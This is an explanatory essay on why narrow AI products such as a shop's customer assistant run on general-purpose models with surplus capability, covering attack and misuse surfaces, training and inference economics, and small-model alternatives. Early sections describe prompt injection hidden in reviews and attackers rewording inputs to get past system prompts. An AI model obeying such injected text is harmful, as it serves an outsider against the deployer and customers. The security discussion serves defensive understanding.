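# Why general-purpose AI models are deployed on narrow tasks with more capability than the tasks need

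## What is surplus capability?

Many commercial AI products do one narrow job but run on a model that can do many others. A typical example is an online shop's customer assistant, which has to answer questions about orders and returns, such as where a parcel is, whether worn shoes can be returned and when a refund will arrive. The model behind it can also write a working computer program, translate a contract and explain a chemical reaction. The shop didn't ask for these other abilities, which came with the model.

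A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and can do many kinds of task when instructed. Many researchers instead say "foundation model", a term that Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They rejected "general-purpose model" because it doesn't convey that these models are unfinished, and they expected people to adapt the models before use. A specialised model does one task or a small family of tasks. An engineer can train one from scratch, fine-tune an existing model (train it further on examples of the task), or distil one (train a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one).

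Our shop instead rents a general-purpose model and writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each customer's message. Bommasani and colleagues recount that GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, could take on a new task from a plain-language description, an ability that nobody had trained it for or expected. Writing a prompt is quick and cheap, and it leaves the trained model unchanged, including its programming skills.

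The assistant therefore comes from two companies. The developer trained the model, and the deployer, in this case the shop, built a product on it and offers that product to users. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, divides the roles differently. It calls a company that builds a model into its own system a "downstream provider", and it defines a "deployer" as whoever uses an AI system under its own authority.

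Inference is running a trained model to produce an answer. Developers charge for it by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word or part of one. For *Beyond Jailbreak*, a security study of applications built on language models, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) paid 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens for one of OpenAI's small models.

A system's attack surface is all the points and functions through which an outsider can make it do something its owner did not intend. For the shop, this includes the chat box and any product review or return note that the assistant reads, since that text can contain a prompt injection, which is wording that makes the model follow someone else's instructions instead of the deployer's. The misuse surface is the range of harmful or unauthorised purposes for which the system's own users could use it. A mild example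 is a customer who has the assistant write his programming homework at the shop's expense.

### Breadth and depth

Surplus capability is the set of tasks that someone can get a deployed system to do, minus the set that its product needs.

Zhang and colleagues formally define the ideal of a model with no surplus capability. Let M be a model, T the set of tasks the application should do, and C the constraints the deployer has placed on M. Suitable inputs should give each task t in T a probability of completion P(t | C) above zero, and no input should do so for any task outside T. The surplus is the set of tasks outside T that some input can still get M to complete. A language model gives some small probability to almost any text, so a usable definition needs a threshold above zero.

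The standard for counting a capability as present depends on the purpose. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on moving abilities from one model to another, requires that the behaviour stay clearly above a baseline across many similar questions and prompts, and survive small rewordings. That is sensible for a business that wants to rely on the ability, but too strict for security, because an attacker who can keep retrying needs only one wording that works. The paper also separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model acquires only through more training. Latent capabilities are part of the surplus even if ordinary customers never see them.

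Surplus breadth is ability in subjects the product does not need, such as the shop assistant's knowledge of chemistry. Surplus depth is more skill within a needed subject than the task requires. For example, the assistant could untangle a return that involves three currencies and a disputed customs charge, but shoppers usually ask about a late parcel. Surplus breadth results from developers training one model for thousands of different customers, while surplus depth results from a deployer picking a stronger model than the job demands, perhaps to be safe or because the firm already uses that model elsewhere. A deployer can reduce depth by renting a smaller model or by installing a router, which is software that sends each request to one of several models and usually reserves the expensive one for hard requests. Neither step reduces breadth much, because the cheaper models are normally general-purpose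 too.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) presents scales that could measure both what a task demands and what a model can do. It rates test questions from 0 to 5 or more on separate kinds of demand. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, provided the question demands less on every other scale. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the question bank holds 16,108 questions from 20 public benchmarks, and each question has 18 such ratings.

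A question about a late parcel would sit near 0 for natural science, so almost all of the 4.3 would be surplus breadth. On a scale that the shop does use, surplus depth would be the gap between what its questions demand and what the model can manage, less a margin for reliability. The shop needs that margin because a model whose ability exactly matches the demand fails half the time, which is too often for a shop.

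### Ability, exposure and permission

A model's capability is separate from how much of that capability a product exposes to users. The same model can sit behind a free text box that accepts any message and returns any answer, or behind two buttons marked "track parcel" and "return item" with replies that follow a template. The model is equally able to write programs in both products, but customers can use that ability only through the text box. Permissions, which are separate from both capability and exposure, determine which tools the system may call, which data it may read, and which accounts it may change.

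Zhang and colleagues found some products that exposed much of the underlying model's capability to users and others that exposed little. An IQ test on Coze, a platform owned by ByteDance, took users through ten questions in a fixed order and did little else. An application on the platform Poe produced an image whatever the user typed. Applications like these rarely did tasks outside their own category because they were built much like traditional software.

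An application can gain permissions without anyone deciding that it should. Zhang and colleagues found a divorce counselling application on Baidu's AgentBuilder platform that had access to Baidu's map service. The platform had added the map tool by default, and the deployer had apparently forgotten to remove it. Of 258 applications with that tool, 117 did not need it.

Security specialists treat surplus permission as a separate problem. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, defines agency as a system's ability to call functions or interface with other systems. It says that damaging actions are made possible by excessive functionality (roughly, tools the product does not need), excessive permissions (rights the tools do not need) or excessive autonomy (actions no human approves). Excessive agency ranks third in the 2026 edition of the list,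 according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities, gives the standard advice to limit an application's access and execution rights to the necessary minimum and to ask the user for confirmation before critical actions.

None of that advice requires a less capable model, but the combination of ability and permission still matters. For example, skill at writing database commands matters little in an assistant that cannot reach a database, but an assistant with write access to the order records could use that skill to issue refunds.

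### Why nobody has a good measure of it

To compute the surplus one would subtract a list of needs from a list of abilities. Both lists are bad.

It can be unclear what a task needs. The AI Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that a provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. "Answers customers' questions about orders" is a valid intended purpose, but it doesn't specify whether the assistant should convert shoe sizes or advise on a gift. The system prompt often doesn't specify this either. Zhang and colleagues examined 11,176 publicly available prompts on AgentBuilder and found that 43.41% placed no limits on what the application should do.

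Even careful prompts leave out most requirements. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three products: a trip adviser, a code explainer and a writer of product descriptions. They wrote prompts that stated only some of the requirements, and checked the outputs for both the stated and the unstated ones. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. So a good part of what a product needs is never written down, and the model's general training supplies it. Stating every requirement doesn't solve this, since accuracy fell by as much as 19% when prompts stated more of them.

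The 41.1% shows less about breadth than it may seem to. Models did best on format (70.7%), such as opening with a summary, and Yang and colleagues think developers had already trained these common habits into them. They did worse on requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about the weather (22.9%). The products therefore drew mostly on the models' general habits of presentation and less on their knowledge of the world.

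A better case for breadth is the variety in what customers type. A customer might write to a shop's assistant in Polish, misspell the product, mention that a birthday is on Saturday and ask whether to cancel the order. To answer messages like this, the assistant needs to know several languages, do some date arithmetic and understand why Saturday matters. Translation is the extreme example, because a feature with that single function still needs a fair amount of chemical vocabulary to translate a chemistry text well. Removing every capability that looks unrelated to a task would therefore make the model worse at the task. Not all breadth is surplus, and ordinary language ability includes both capabilities the task needs and capabilities it doesn't.

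The list of abilities is no better, because a test reveals only what its author thought to test. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, tried to get around this by having one model invent tasks for another. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o propose tasks for itself over 5,000 rounds and filtered out any that were too close to a task already found. This yielded 1,330 distinct tasks in 25 clusters, from Sudoku to interpreting legal texts. By the end, about a fifth of new proposals were still passing the filter. GPT-4o itself judged which tasks were new, and the total includes tasks it failed. Still, the search was far from exhausted at that rate, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

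A product's surplus looks smaller than it is if the list of the model's abilities is incomplete, and larger if the list of the task's needs is incomplete. Anyone who quotes a single figure for the surplus should say how they drew up both lists.

### Cheap complexity

Computing went through something similar before language models. In 2018 Thomas Dullien, a security researcher at Google's Project Zero, gave a keynote at CyCon, NATO's conference on cyber conflict. Andrew Appel summarised it in Princeton CITP's *The anomaly of cheap complexity*. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2022) quoted that summary in *Security and Cheap Complexity* to support his old maxim that complexity is the worst enemy of security.

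Appel wondered why voting machines are so complex when counting votes is simple. A machine that counts votes carries an operating system, a bootloader and several layers of firmware, and an attacker who controls any one layer could swap in a false counting program.

Dullien attributes surplus capability to price. For most of history a more complex device cost more than a simple one, but computing reversed this. Any computer can simulate any other, so a manufacturer that wants a simple device can buy a general processor and write software that makes it behave like one. General processors cost very little because they sell in such large numbers. The ARM Cortex-M0 sells for pennies and is more powerful than some supercomputers of the twentieth century. A custom chip that could only count votes would be easier to secure but very expensive. Similarly, a huge general operating system is free, while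 a small purpose-built one is not. Dullien cited a character in a Robert Heinlein novel who asks whether you would attach a bathtub to an electric motor simply because one was available. He said this is what we get with software, because it makes the bathtub almost free.

Surplus capability remains in a system even when its designer ignores it. CyberSecPolitics' *Security, Moore's Law, and Cheap Complexity* (2018) paraphrases Dullien's talk as saying that software creates a simplified machine from a complex processor, and exploits unlock the complexity again. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) credits Sergey Bratus with the idea of a "weird machine", which treats exploitation as a form of programming in which the attacker's input drives parts of the target through computations that its designers never intended. Researchers have found weird machines even in the data that programs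 use to handle errors, and they often show that a weird machine can in principle carry out any computation. In Dullien's experience, only controlling complexity had ever brought real security gains. He put the chance that society gets this right at 10%.

Much of what is true of the processor also applies to a language model. The deployer makes a complicated, general system imitate a simple one. Zhang and colleagues describe the programmer's work as shifting from implementing capabilities to restricting them, because an application built on a language model starts with all the model's capabilities, whereas a traditional application does only what someone wrote code for. Bommasani and colleagues warned that because so many products share a few models, a flaw in one model passes to every product built on it.

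The comparison fails because software and system prompts impose restrictions differently. A processor executes the instructions it receives, so software can confine it by exact rules. To escape, an attacker needs a flaw, which the owner can then repair. (Dullien notes that real chips are deterministic only most of the time, and that attackers have exploited the exceptions.) A system prompt reaches the model as text, alongside the customer's text, and makes some outputs less likely without making any impossible. An attacker can therefore get past it with more effective wording, without finding a flaw, and in tests system prompts often fail to restrict the model. Their effectiveness also varies by model. Zhang and colleagues found that the same restrictive prompt was much weaker on Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, than on Baidu's Wenxin.

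Models differ from these examples in ways that both help and hurt the deployer. A processor will run any program that fits in its memory, but an attacker has to supply the program, whereas a model can write it for an attacker who doesn't know how. However, prompting can't bring out an ability that the model didn't gain in training, so a deployer can reduce the surplus by choosing a weaker model. Heinlein's bathtub doesn't help the motor run, but part of a model's apparently idle breadth lets the shop assistant understand a misspelt complaint in Polish. A deployer has to identify that part before removing the rest.

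## How does the cost of training favour one general model?

Developers of general-purpose models benefit from the same cost structure that makes general processors cheap. A developer pays a large sum once to train a model, however many people use it, and a small sum for each use. Economists call these the fixed cost and the marginal cost. If training costs F, each use costs c, and the model is used Q times over its lifetime, the average cost per use is F/Q + c.

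Suppose, with invented numbers, that training costs $100 million and each answer costs one cent to produce. Over a billion answers, training adds ten cents to each, for a total of 11 cents. Over 100 billion answers, it adds a tenth of a cent, for a total of 1.1 cents. More customers would then hardly lower the average cost, because almost all of it is the one cent needed to produce each answer. The developer still wants them, since any answer that sells for more than a cent helps pay for the training.

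The formula also applies when all the uses are alike. A developer that could sell 100 billion answers about parcels would spread the cost of a parcel model just as thinly. The reason to put many tasks into one model is a separate effect, economies of scope. John Panzar and Robert Willig, the economists who coined the term, wrote in a 1981 article that economies of scope exist when making products A and B together costs less than making them separately, or C(A,B) < C(A) + C(B). They traced the saving to inputs that a firm buys for one product and can then use for another.

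### What the products share

Language ability is the largest shared input. The shop's assistant needs a good deal of it to handle messages like the misspelt complaint in Polish, and an invoice reader needs much of the same ability, so a firm that trains both from scratch pays to train the shared part twice.

The products can also share training data. Bommasani and colleagues trace this to self-supervised training, in which a model learns from raw text without labels. Engineers had long trained models on examples that people labelled by hand, and the expense of labelling limited how many they could use. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned instead by predicting missing words in ordinary sentences. Any text can be used this way, so one collection can serve every product, including those in fields where labelled examples are scarce. By 2021 almost all the leading language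 systems were adaptations of a handful of models.

Products built on the same model also share the benefits of its engineering and safety testing. If a developer tests whether its model will explain how to make a poison, the result is useful to every deployer of that model, although each product still needs some tests of its own. An improvement to the model can benefit every product built on it.

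Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a Brookings Institution working paper, give the example of one model that plans holidays and also finds errors in computer code. They are a little inconsistent about the savings from using one model for several tasks, mentioning "some" economies of scope in the summary but expecting very large ones in the main text. They support the point with examples but don't estimate the saving.

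This example uses invented numbers to show what the size of the saving depends on. A general-purpose model costs $100m to train and $0.1m to adapt to each product. A specialised model costs $20m to train from scratch, and a firm that trains several saves nothing from one to the next. For n products, the total cost in millions of dollars is 100 + 0.1n with the general-purpose model and 20n with specialised models.

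| Number of products | One general model, adapted to each | Separate specialised models | General model's cost per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.1m | $20m | $100.1m |
| 3 | $100.3m | $60m | $33.4m |
| 5 | $100.5m | $100m | $20.1m |
| 6 | $100.6m | $120m | $16.8m |
| 100 | $110m | $2,000m | $1.1m |
| 1,000 | $200m | $20,000m | $0.2m |

With three products, the specialised models are much cheaper, and with five they are still cheaper by $0.5m. From the sixth product on, the general model is cheaper, and each further product adds $19.9m to the saving. The break-even point is F/(s − a), where F is the cost of training the general model, s is the cost of a specialised model and a is the cost of adapting the general one. Here that is 100/19.9, or just over five products. A developer with thousands of customers is far past that point. The example leaves out running costs and assumes that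 both kinds of model do the job equally well.

### What a frontier model costs to train

The invented $100m is close to the real cost of a leading model of 2023. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, studied 41 models, each among the ten that had used the most computing power when it came out. Their main method adds the cost of electricity to the value that the chips, servers and networking lose during the final training run. They assume hardware keeps about 72% of its value after a year, so a run of a few months uses up only a small part of the purchase price. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40m and Google's Gemini Ultra $30m. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues consider those too high because big developers own their chips or negotiate private rates.

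Neither figure is quite the F of the formula, because a developer also pays for experiments, failed runs and staff. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run, which raises the hardware cost alone to $90m for GPT-4. In the four models they examined in this detail, research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost. GPT-4 had 284 listed contributors, against 25 for GPT-3. F for GPT-4 was therefore above $100m. Buying the chips outright would have cost about $800m, which matters to a newcomer but overstates F because the chips can be reused.

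Cottier and colleagues found that training costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). At that rate, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. *Trends in AI*, a page that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, gives a faster rate of 3.5 a year. It also reports that training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020. Epoch AI's cost and compute rates are consistent if each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation every year, which is close to its own figure of 1.49 for chips since 2023.

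The largest training cost estimate for a named model is $490m, for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI gives this estimate on an undated page and uses two methods to calculate it. One multiplies 246 million hours of chip time by a rental price of roughly $2 an hour, and the other adds the chips' loss of value to the cost of power. The results agree, but this is limited confirmation because both methods depend on the same estimate of the computing used, which Epoch AI worked out largely from vague public statements by xAI.

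Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for the closed models of 2026, whose developers do not release the weights (the numbers set during training, also called parameters). Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database and finds that it rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, or about a doubling each year, which is well below either published trend. Missing data is a likelier explanation than developers holding back. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, reports that frontier developers have stopped disclosing how many parameters their models have. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* records that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433m in the whole of 2023.

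Anthropic's accounts, which it published in 2026 ahead of selling shares to the public, also give a rough test of the formula. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of 2026 the company spent at least $5.93 billion of its computing bill on training, research and internal use, and $2.38 billion on serving customers. A year earlier the figures were $1.20 billion and $1.02 billion. Revenue rose from $1.16 billion to $16.29 billion. If revenue stands in for Q, the part of the bill that resembles a fixed cost behaved as F/Q should, falling from about $1.03 to $0.36 per dollar of revenue even though its total grew fivefold.

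These figures are company totals and cover several models, including some that Anthropic may never sell. They are also better evidence for the benefit of selling more (scale) than for the benefit of covering more kinds of task (scope). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reports that much of the revenue growth came from businesses using Claude, Anthropic's model, to write software and handle office work. Selling much more programming help would also have spread the cost of a model built only for programming.

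### Why developers keep adding ability

Developers have a reason to keep improving a model after it can handle ordinary requests, because customers with hard tasks will pay for a better one. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and about 250 of them spend $10m or more. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers rent models from many companies. They found that programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, whereas people doing translation and role-play mostly used considerably weaker ones.

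When a developer adds a skill for programmers, it goes into the same set of weights as everything else. A shop that rents the model for its customer assistant also gets the skill, at no extra training cost to the developer. To withhold it, the developer would have to make and test a second model, and the shop has no reason to pay more for a model that can do less. The assistant's surplus capability can therefore grow with each new version without the shop requesting it.

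Commitments to future spending add to the pressure. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* notes that Anthropic has committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of computing and needs annual revenue of the same order to recoup it. Some of that computing will serve customers rather than train models, but a company with commitments this large can hardly afford to turn away whole categories of work.

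This account assumes that the shop and the programmers rent the same model, but many buyers prefer the smaller, cheaper models that developers also sell. Developers want to recover the cost of training a small model from as many kinds of customer as possible too, so even a small model can write programs and discuss chemistry, though less well than a large one. The economics of training therefore explain why models of every size can do more kinds of task than a particular customer needs. They explain why a model is better at the customer's own task than it needs to be only when the developer built that model for more demanding customers.

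### When someone else has paid for the training

Some developers publish their models' weights, so that anyone with suitable computers can run the models. Meta released Llama 2 this way in July 2023, free for research and commercial use. Vipra and Korinek suggest several business reasons for giving away such an expensive model. Free weights attract outside engineers to the developer's tools, and the developer can charge for hosting the model. Meta could also still hope to lead among open models, though it had not been first to market.

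For anyone who adopts an open-weight model, F is zero. In the worked example, the general model would then cost $0.1m for the first product, against $20m for a specialised model trained from scratch. The adopter no longer needs six products, or even two, to justify the general model, so a small firm with one task is better off starting from somebody else's general model.

Open weights also change the price of renting a model. Any hosting company can offer an open model, and Demirer and colleagues found some models with more than 20 hosts. These companies don't have to recover the cost of training, so competition can push their prices down towards c. At the same level of benchmark performance, open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones. Training cost can't explain the whole gap, because closed developers also take a profit and their models may be better in ways that benchmarks miss.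 Customers seem to think closed models are better, since open models never reached 30% of the tokens despite their lower prices.

The same free weights that weaken the case for training a narrow model from scratch also make it cheaper to get a specialised model, by fine-tuning or distilling an open one. Demirer and colleagues saw both kinds in use.

### Concentration in the market

In 2023 Vipra and Korinek argued that these costs pushed the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everybody more cheaply than two or more could. If two companies each train a large model for the same tasks, together they pay F twice. A single company would keep production costs lowest, but it would also have the power to raise prices. The scarcity of data, chips and experienced engineers would also keep newcomers out. They expected intense competition among less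 capable models, which cost less to train.

Vipra and Korinek's second forecast has done better than their first. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 companies and groups making models at the start of 2025 and 85 by December. Most of the newcomers released open models, while the number of closed developers stayed roughly stable, much as Vipra and Korinek would have predicted. However, Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in the year, and the leading model usually kept its position for only a few months. OpenRouter's data probably overstate the turnover, because the service attracts customers who want to switch models easily. Vipra and Korinek had allowed for either one leading producer or a few, and the market appears to have a few, with the lead changing among them.

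Surplus capability can arise without a monopoly, because each developer gains by spreading its own training costs over many tasks. A market with five such companies therefore tends to produce five general-purpose models. Competition does lead to some specialisation in what each model is best at. Demirer and colleagues found that no model led in every kind of use, and that models of similar overall ability led in different applications. But a model that leads in programming can still translate a contract, and its developer has a financial reason to sell it for that too.

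### Where the argument runs out

Training costs explain well why almost nobody trains a narrow language model from scratch. They also explain some exceptions, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting how proteins fold. Knowing a human language such as Polish doesn't help with that task. When two tasks share few inputs, the cost of training one model for both, C(A,B), is not much less than the cost of training two, C(A) + C(B), so a separate model can make sense.

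The argument is much weaker for a firm that could fine-tune a small existing model. Vipra and Korinek note that fine-tuning costs far less than the original training because it takes less time, data and computing power. Labelled examples can be expensive, but the customer often has them already. A healthcare provider has records of past treatment, and our shop has years of answered questions about parcels. If a specialised model made this way costs $0.2m instead of $20m in the worked example, the break-even point rises from just over five products to 1,000. If it costs $0.1m, the same as adapting the general model, there is no break-even point, because the general model saves nothing on each product to offset its $100m cost.

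Even this comparison favours the general model too much, because it is made from the developer's point of view. The shop does not directly pay anyone's training bill. F is a sunk cost, money already spent that no later decision can recover, and it affects the shop only through the price of renting a model. If the shop prefers a rented general-purpose model to a fine-tuned small one, it must have a reason other than the economics of training.

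Training costs also don't explain why a firm would choose a large general-purpose model over a small one. Both spread their training costs over many tasks, and the small one costs less to train. Small models can also be surprisingly capable. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, achieves comparable results on several benchmarks. A developer that has already paid to train a large model may sell access cheaply to win customers, but it can't keep the price below the cost of running the model for long. Any lasting reason to choose the larger model must therefore come from how well it works or what it costs to run and maintain.

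## When is a shared general model cheaper to run than a dedicated one?

The cost per request of running a model depends largely on how much of the time its hardware is in use. A model shared by thousands of customers can keep its hardware in use day and night. If our shop hosted its own model, it would pay for hardware that sat idle overnight while its customers were asleep.

### How one model serves many customers

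The host first loads the model's weights into the memory of one or more processors. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the processor reads every weight from memory and uses it in one multiplication and one addition. Reading a weight takes far longer than doing the arithmetic, but the processor can use each weight it reads for many customers' answers at once. Engineers call this batching, and the batch size is the number of requests that share each reading of the weights.

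Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives formulas for the simplest case, which is a model on a single processor handling short conversations. Suppose the model has N weights of s bytes each. The processor reads B bytes and does C operations per second, and b is the batch size. Then:

- time to produce each customer's next token = the larger of sN/B (reading) and 2Nb/C (calculating)
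- processor time per token = that time divided by b

Erdil's example processor is the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022. He assumes that in practice it reads about 2.5 trillion bytes and does 700 trillion operations per second. A model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, so reading the weights once takes about 6.5 milliseconds. The calculations for one token take 0.023 milliseconds. The processor could therefore calculate one token each for about 283 customers in the time it takes to read the weights once. This table applies the formulas to an H100 that rents for $3.99 an hour.

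| Batch size | Tokens per second for each customer | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 155 | $7.17 |
| 10 | 155 | 1,550 | $0.72 |
| 100 | 155 | 15,500 | $0.07 |
| 283 | 155 | 43,800 | $0.025 |
| 566 | 77 | 43,800 | $0.025 |

Until a batch reaches 283 requests, adding another customer's request costs the host almost nothing and doesn't slow the others down. Beyond that, every answer gets slower and the cost per token stops falling, so the host does better to start a second copy of the model. The best batch size is sC/(2B), where s is the number of bytes per parameter, C is the chip's computing speed in operations per second, and B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. It doesn't depend on the size of the model.

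Real hosts perform worse than the table suggests. Erdil estimates that a model with 70 billion weights uses about 17% of the processor's practical capacity for arithmetic when it generates output. He expects 50% or more when it processes a customer's message, because the processor can work on all the input tokens in parallel.

Batching also saves less on long documents. Customers share the weights, but each conversation has its own intermediate results, which the processor must reread for every new token. For Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, these results take up 36 gigabytes in a 100,000-token conversation. With more than seven such conversations in a batch, the processor spends longer reading these results than reading the weights. At $2 an hour, reading the results alone costs about $6 per million output tokens, however many customers share the model. This cost is negligible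 for a short question about a parcel but matters for a product that reads long contracts.

### The break-even volume

A shared model is cheaper than a dedicated server when monthly usage is below V = H/p tokens, where H is the server's monthly cost and p is the shared model's price per token. At the $2 an hour that Erdil assumed, one H100 costs $1,460 for a 730-hour month. If the shared model costs $0.50 per million tokens, V is about 2.9 billion tokens. A shop assistant that uses 100 million tokens a month would cost $50 a month on the shared model.

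The gap is wider at recent prices. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a consultancy's page updated in October 2026, lists an H100 at $3.99 an hour from Runpod, $4.50 from Nebius and $6.88 from Amazon's cloud service. At Runpod's price, H is $2,913 a month. The table compares that one dedicated processor with each of the three general-purpose models on OpenAI's price list. It assumes the shop assistant takes in four tokens for every token it writes, since each request includes the system prompt and details of the order.

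| Shared model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Average price | Shop's monthly bill | Break-even volume per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.18 | $18 | 16.2 billion tokens |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $3.60 | $360 | 809 million tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $18 | $1,800 | 162 million tokens |

At 100 million tokens a month, the shop pays less for any of the three than for a processor of its own. Its traffic averages 38 tokens a second, less than a thousandth of what the processor could in theory produce with full batches.

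The break-even volume is valid only if one processor can handle it. For Luna, that volume is about 6,200 tokens a second, of which 1,200 are output. If a model with 8 billion weights reaches the rates of use that Erdil gives for the larger model, an H100 can generate about 7,400 output tokens a second or process about 21,900 input tokens a second. Steady traffic at the break-even volume would then keep it busy about 39% of the time. One processor is enough unless traffic peaks at more than about two and a half times the average. Shops do have peaks, such as the weeks before Christmas, and adding a second processor would double H.

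A larger dedicated model may cost more than a shared one at any volume. Erdil's efficient arrangement for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, uses seven H100s and costs $0.27 per million output tokens if each H100 costs $2 an hour. At $3.99 an hour, even if the processors are never idle, the cost rises to $0.54, which is more than OpenAI charges for the same amount of output from Luna.

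A dedicated model also needs someone to keep its server running. Suppose this takes a fifth of the time of an engineer who costs $15,000 a month (both figures are invented). The formula becomes V = (H + S)/p, where S is the staff cost of $3,000, and the break-even volume against Luna roughly doubles to 33 billion tokens. One processor could just about serve that volume, but it would be busy nearly 80% of the time. The shared model needs engineers too, but its customers split the cost.

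These volumes can change quickly. OpenAI cut the price of Luna's predecessor by 80% in July 2026, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). At the price before the cut, and with an H100 at Runpod's August rate of $3.29 an hour, the break-even volume would have been about 1.2 billion tokens. By October it was more than 13 times as high, mostly because shared models had become cheaper, but also because processors had become more expensive.

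OpenAI attributes the cut to greater efficiency. For example, it says that rewriting low-level software helped reduce the cost of serving a model by 20%. Such an improvement lowers the cost of every customer's requests, while a shop with its own server has to find and install improvements itself. But 20% is much less than the 80% price cut, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. If competition has pushed Luna's price below a level that OpenAI can sustain, the price could rise again, which would lower the break-even volume.

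### The argument for small models

The best-known argument against using large general models for narrow work comes from *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025). It concerns agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. Agents make many simple, repetitive requests, and Belcak and colleagues say a small model could handle most of them. They define a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

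"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" says that serving a model with 70 to 175 billion weights takes 10 to 30 times as much response time, energy and arithmetic as serving one with 7 billion. The paper cites other publications for this range and did not measure it. The range is plausible if both models are equally busy. In Erdil's simplest case, the cost per token at the best batch size is proportional to the number of weights, so the larger models would cost 10 to 25 times as much per token.

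The models may not be equally busy, though. If a small model is 10 times cheaper when both are fully used, it loses that advantage once its processor is less than a tenth as busy as the large model's. If it is 30 times cheaper, the threshold is a thirtieth. A dedicated server for our shop would be far below both thresholds.

Belcak and colleagues accept that a host will find it harder to keep a specialised model busy than a general one, and that calculations of running cost often omit the expense of setting up servers and keeping skilled staff, which would fall on the company building the agent. They say "the jury is still out" on whether these costs cancel the savings from a smaller model. But they argue that set-up costs are falling and that improving scheduling software lets hosts divide a large group of processors among models more flexibly.

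The authors work at Nvidia but say their views are their own. Nvidia's interest in the question is mixed, because serving the same traffic takes fewer processors with small models but more with half-empty private servers. The reply about scheduling is more clearly connected to Nvidia, since two of its three sources are about Dynamo, the company's own software for serving models.

That reply is strongest for a cloud company that hosts hundreds of small models and can move processors between them. A company that rents one processor for one model can't do this. The reply about set-up costs fitted the evidence at the time. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the market price of an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $3.34 in the second quarter of 2025. The trend reversed in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*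 reports figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that put the rise in H100 rents since January at 35%. Rent is only part of the cost of setting up a server, but deployers pay it every hour.

### Energy

The energy comparison also depends on batching. For *Power Hungry Processing*, a 2024 conference paper that was an early systematic comparison, Sasha Luccioni, Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell ran 88 models on ten tasks. They found that general-purpose generative models used far more energy than task-specific models for the same work, even when the models were of similar size. This is probably in part because a model built to sort reviews into positive and negative can classify a review in one pass through its weights, while a generative model needs a pass for every token it generates.

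Luccioni and her co-authors sent requests one at a time, so their results describe a lightly used server better than a busy shared one, where hundreds of requests can share the energy of each pass. The models they tested are also several generations old. Belcak and colleagues include energy in their more recent range of 10 to 30, but this depends on the same condition as their claim about cost, because an idle processor still draws power. A fair comparison would require measuring both kinds of model under realistic traffic, including idle hours.

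### Specialised models can share too

A host can avoid most of the idle time of specialised models by running many of them on one base model. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), in which an engineer trains a small add-on called an adapter and leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes them. If a layer of the model multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, the adapted layer computes xW + xAB, where A and B are two much thinner tables. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, A might typically have 64 columns and B 64 rows, so together they contain about 3% as many numbers as W.

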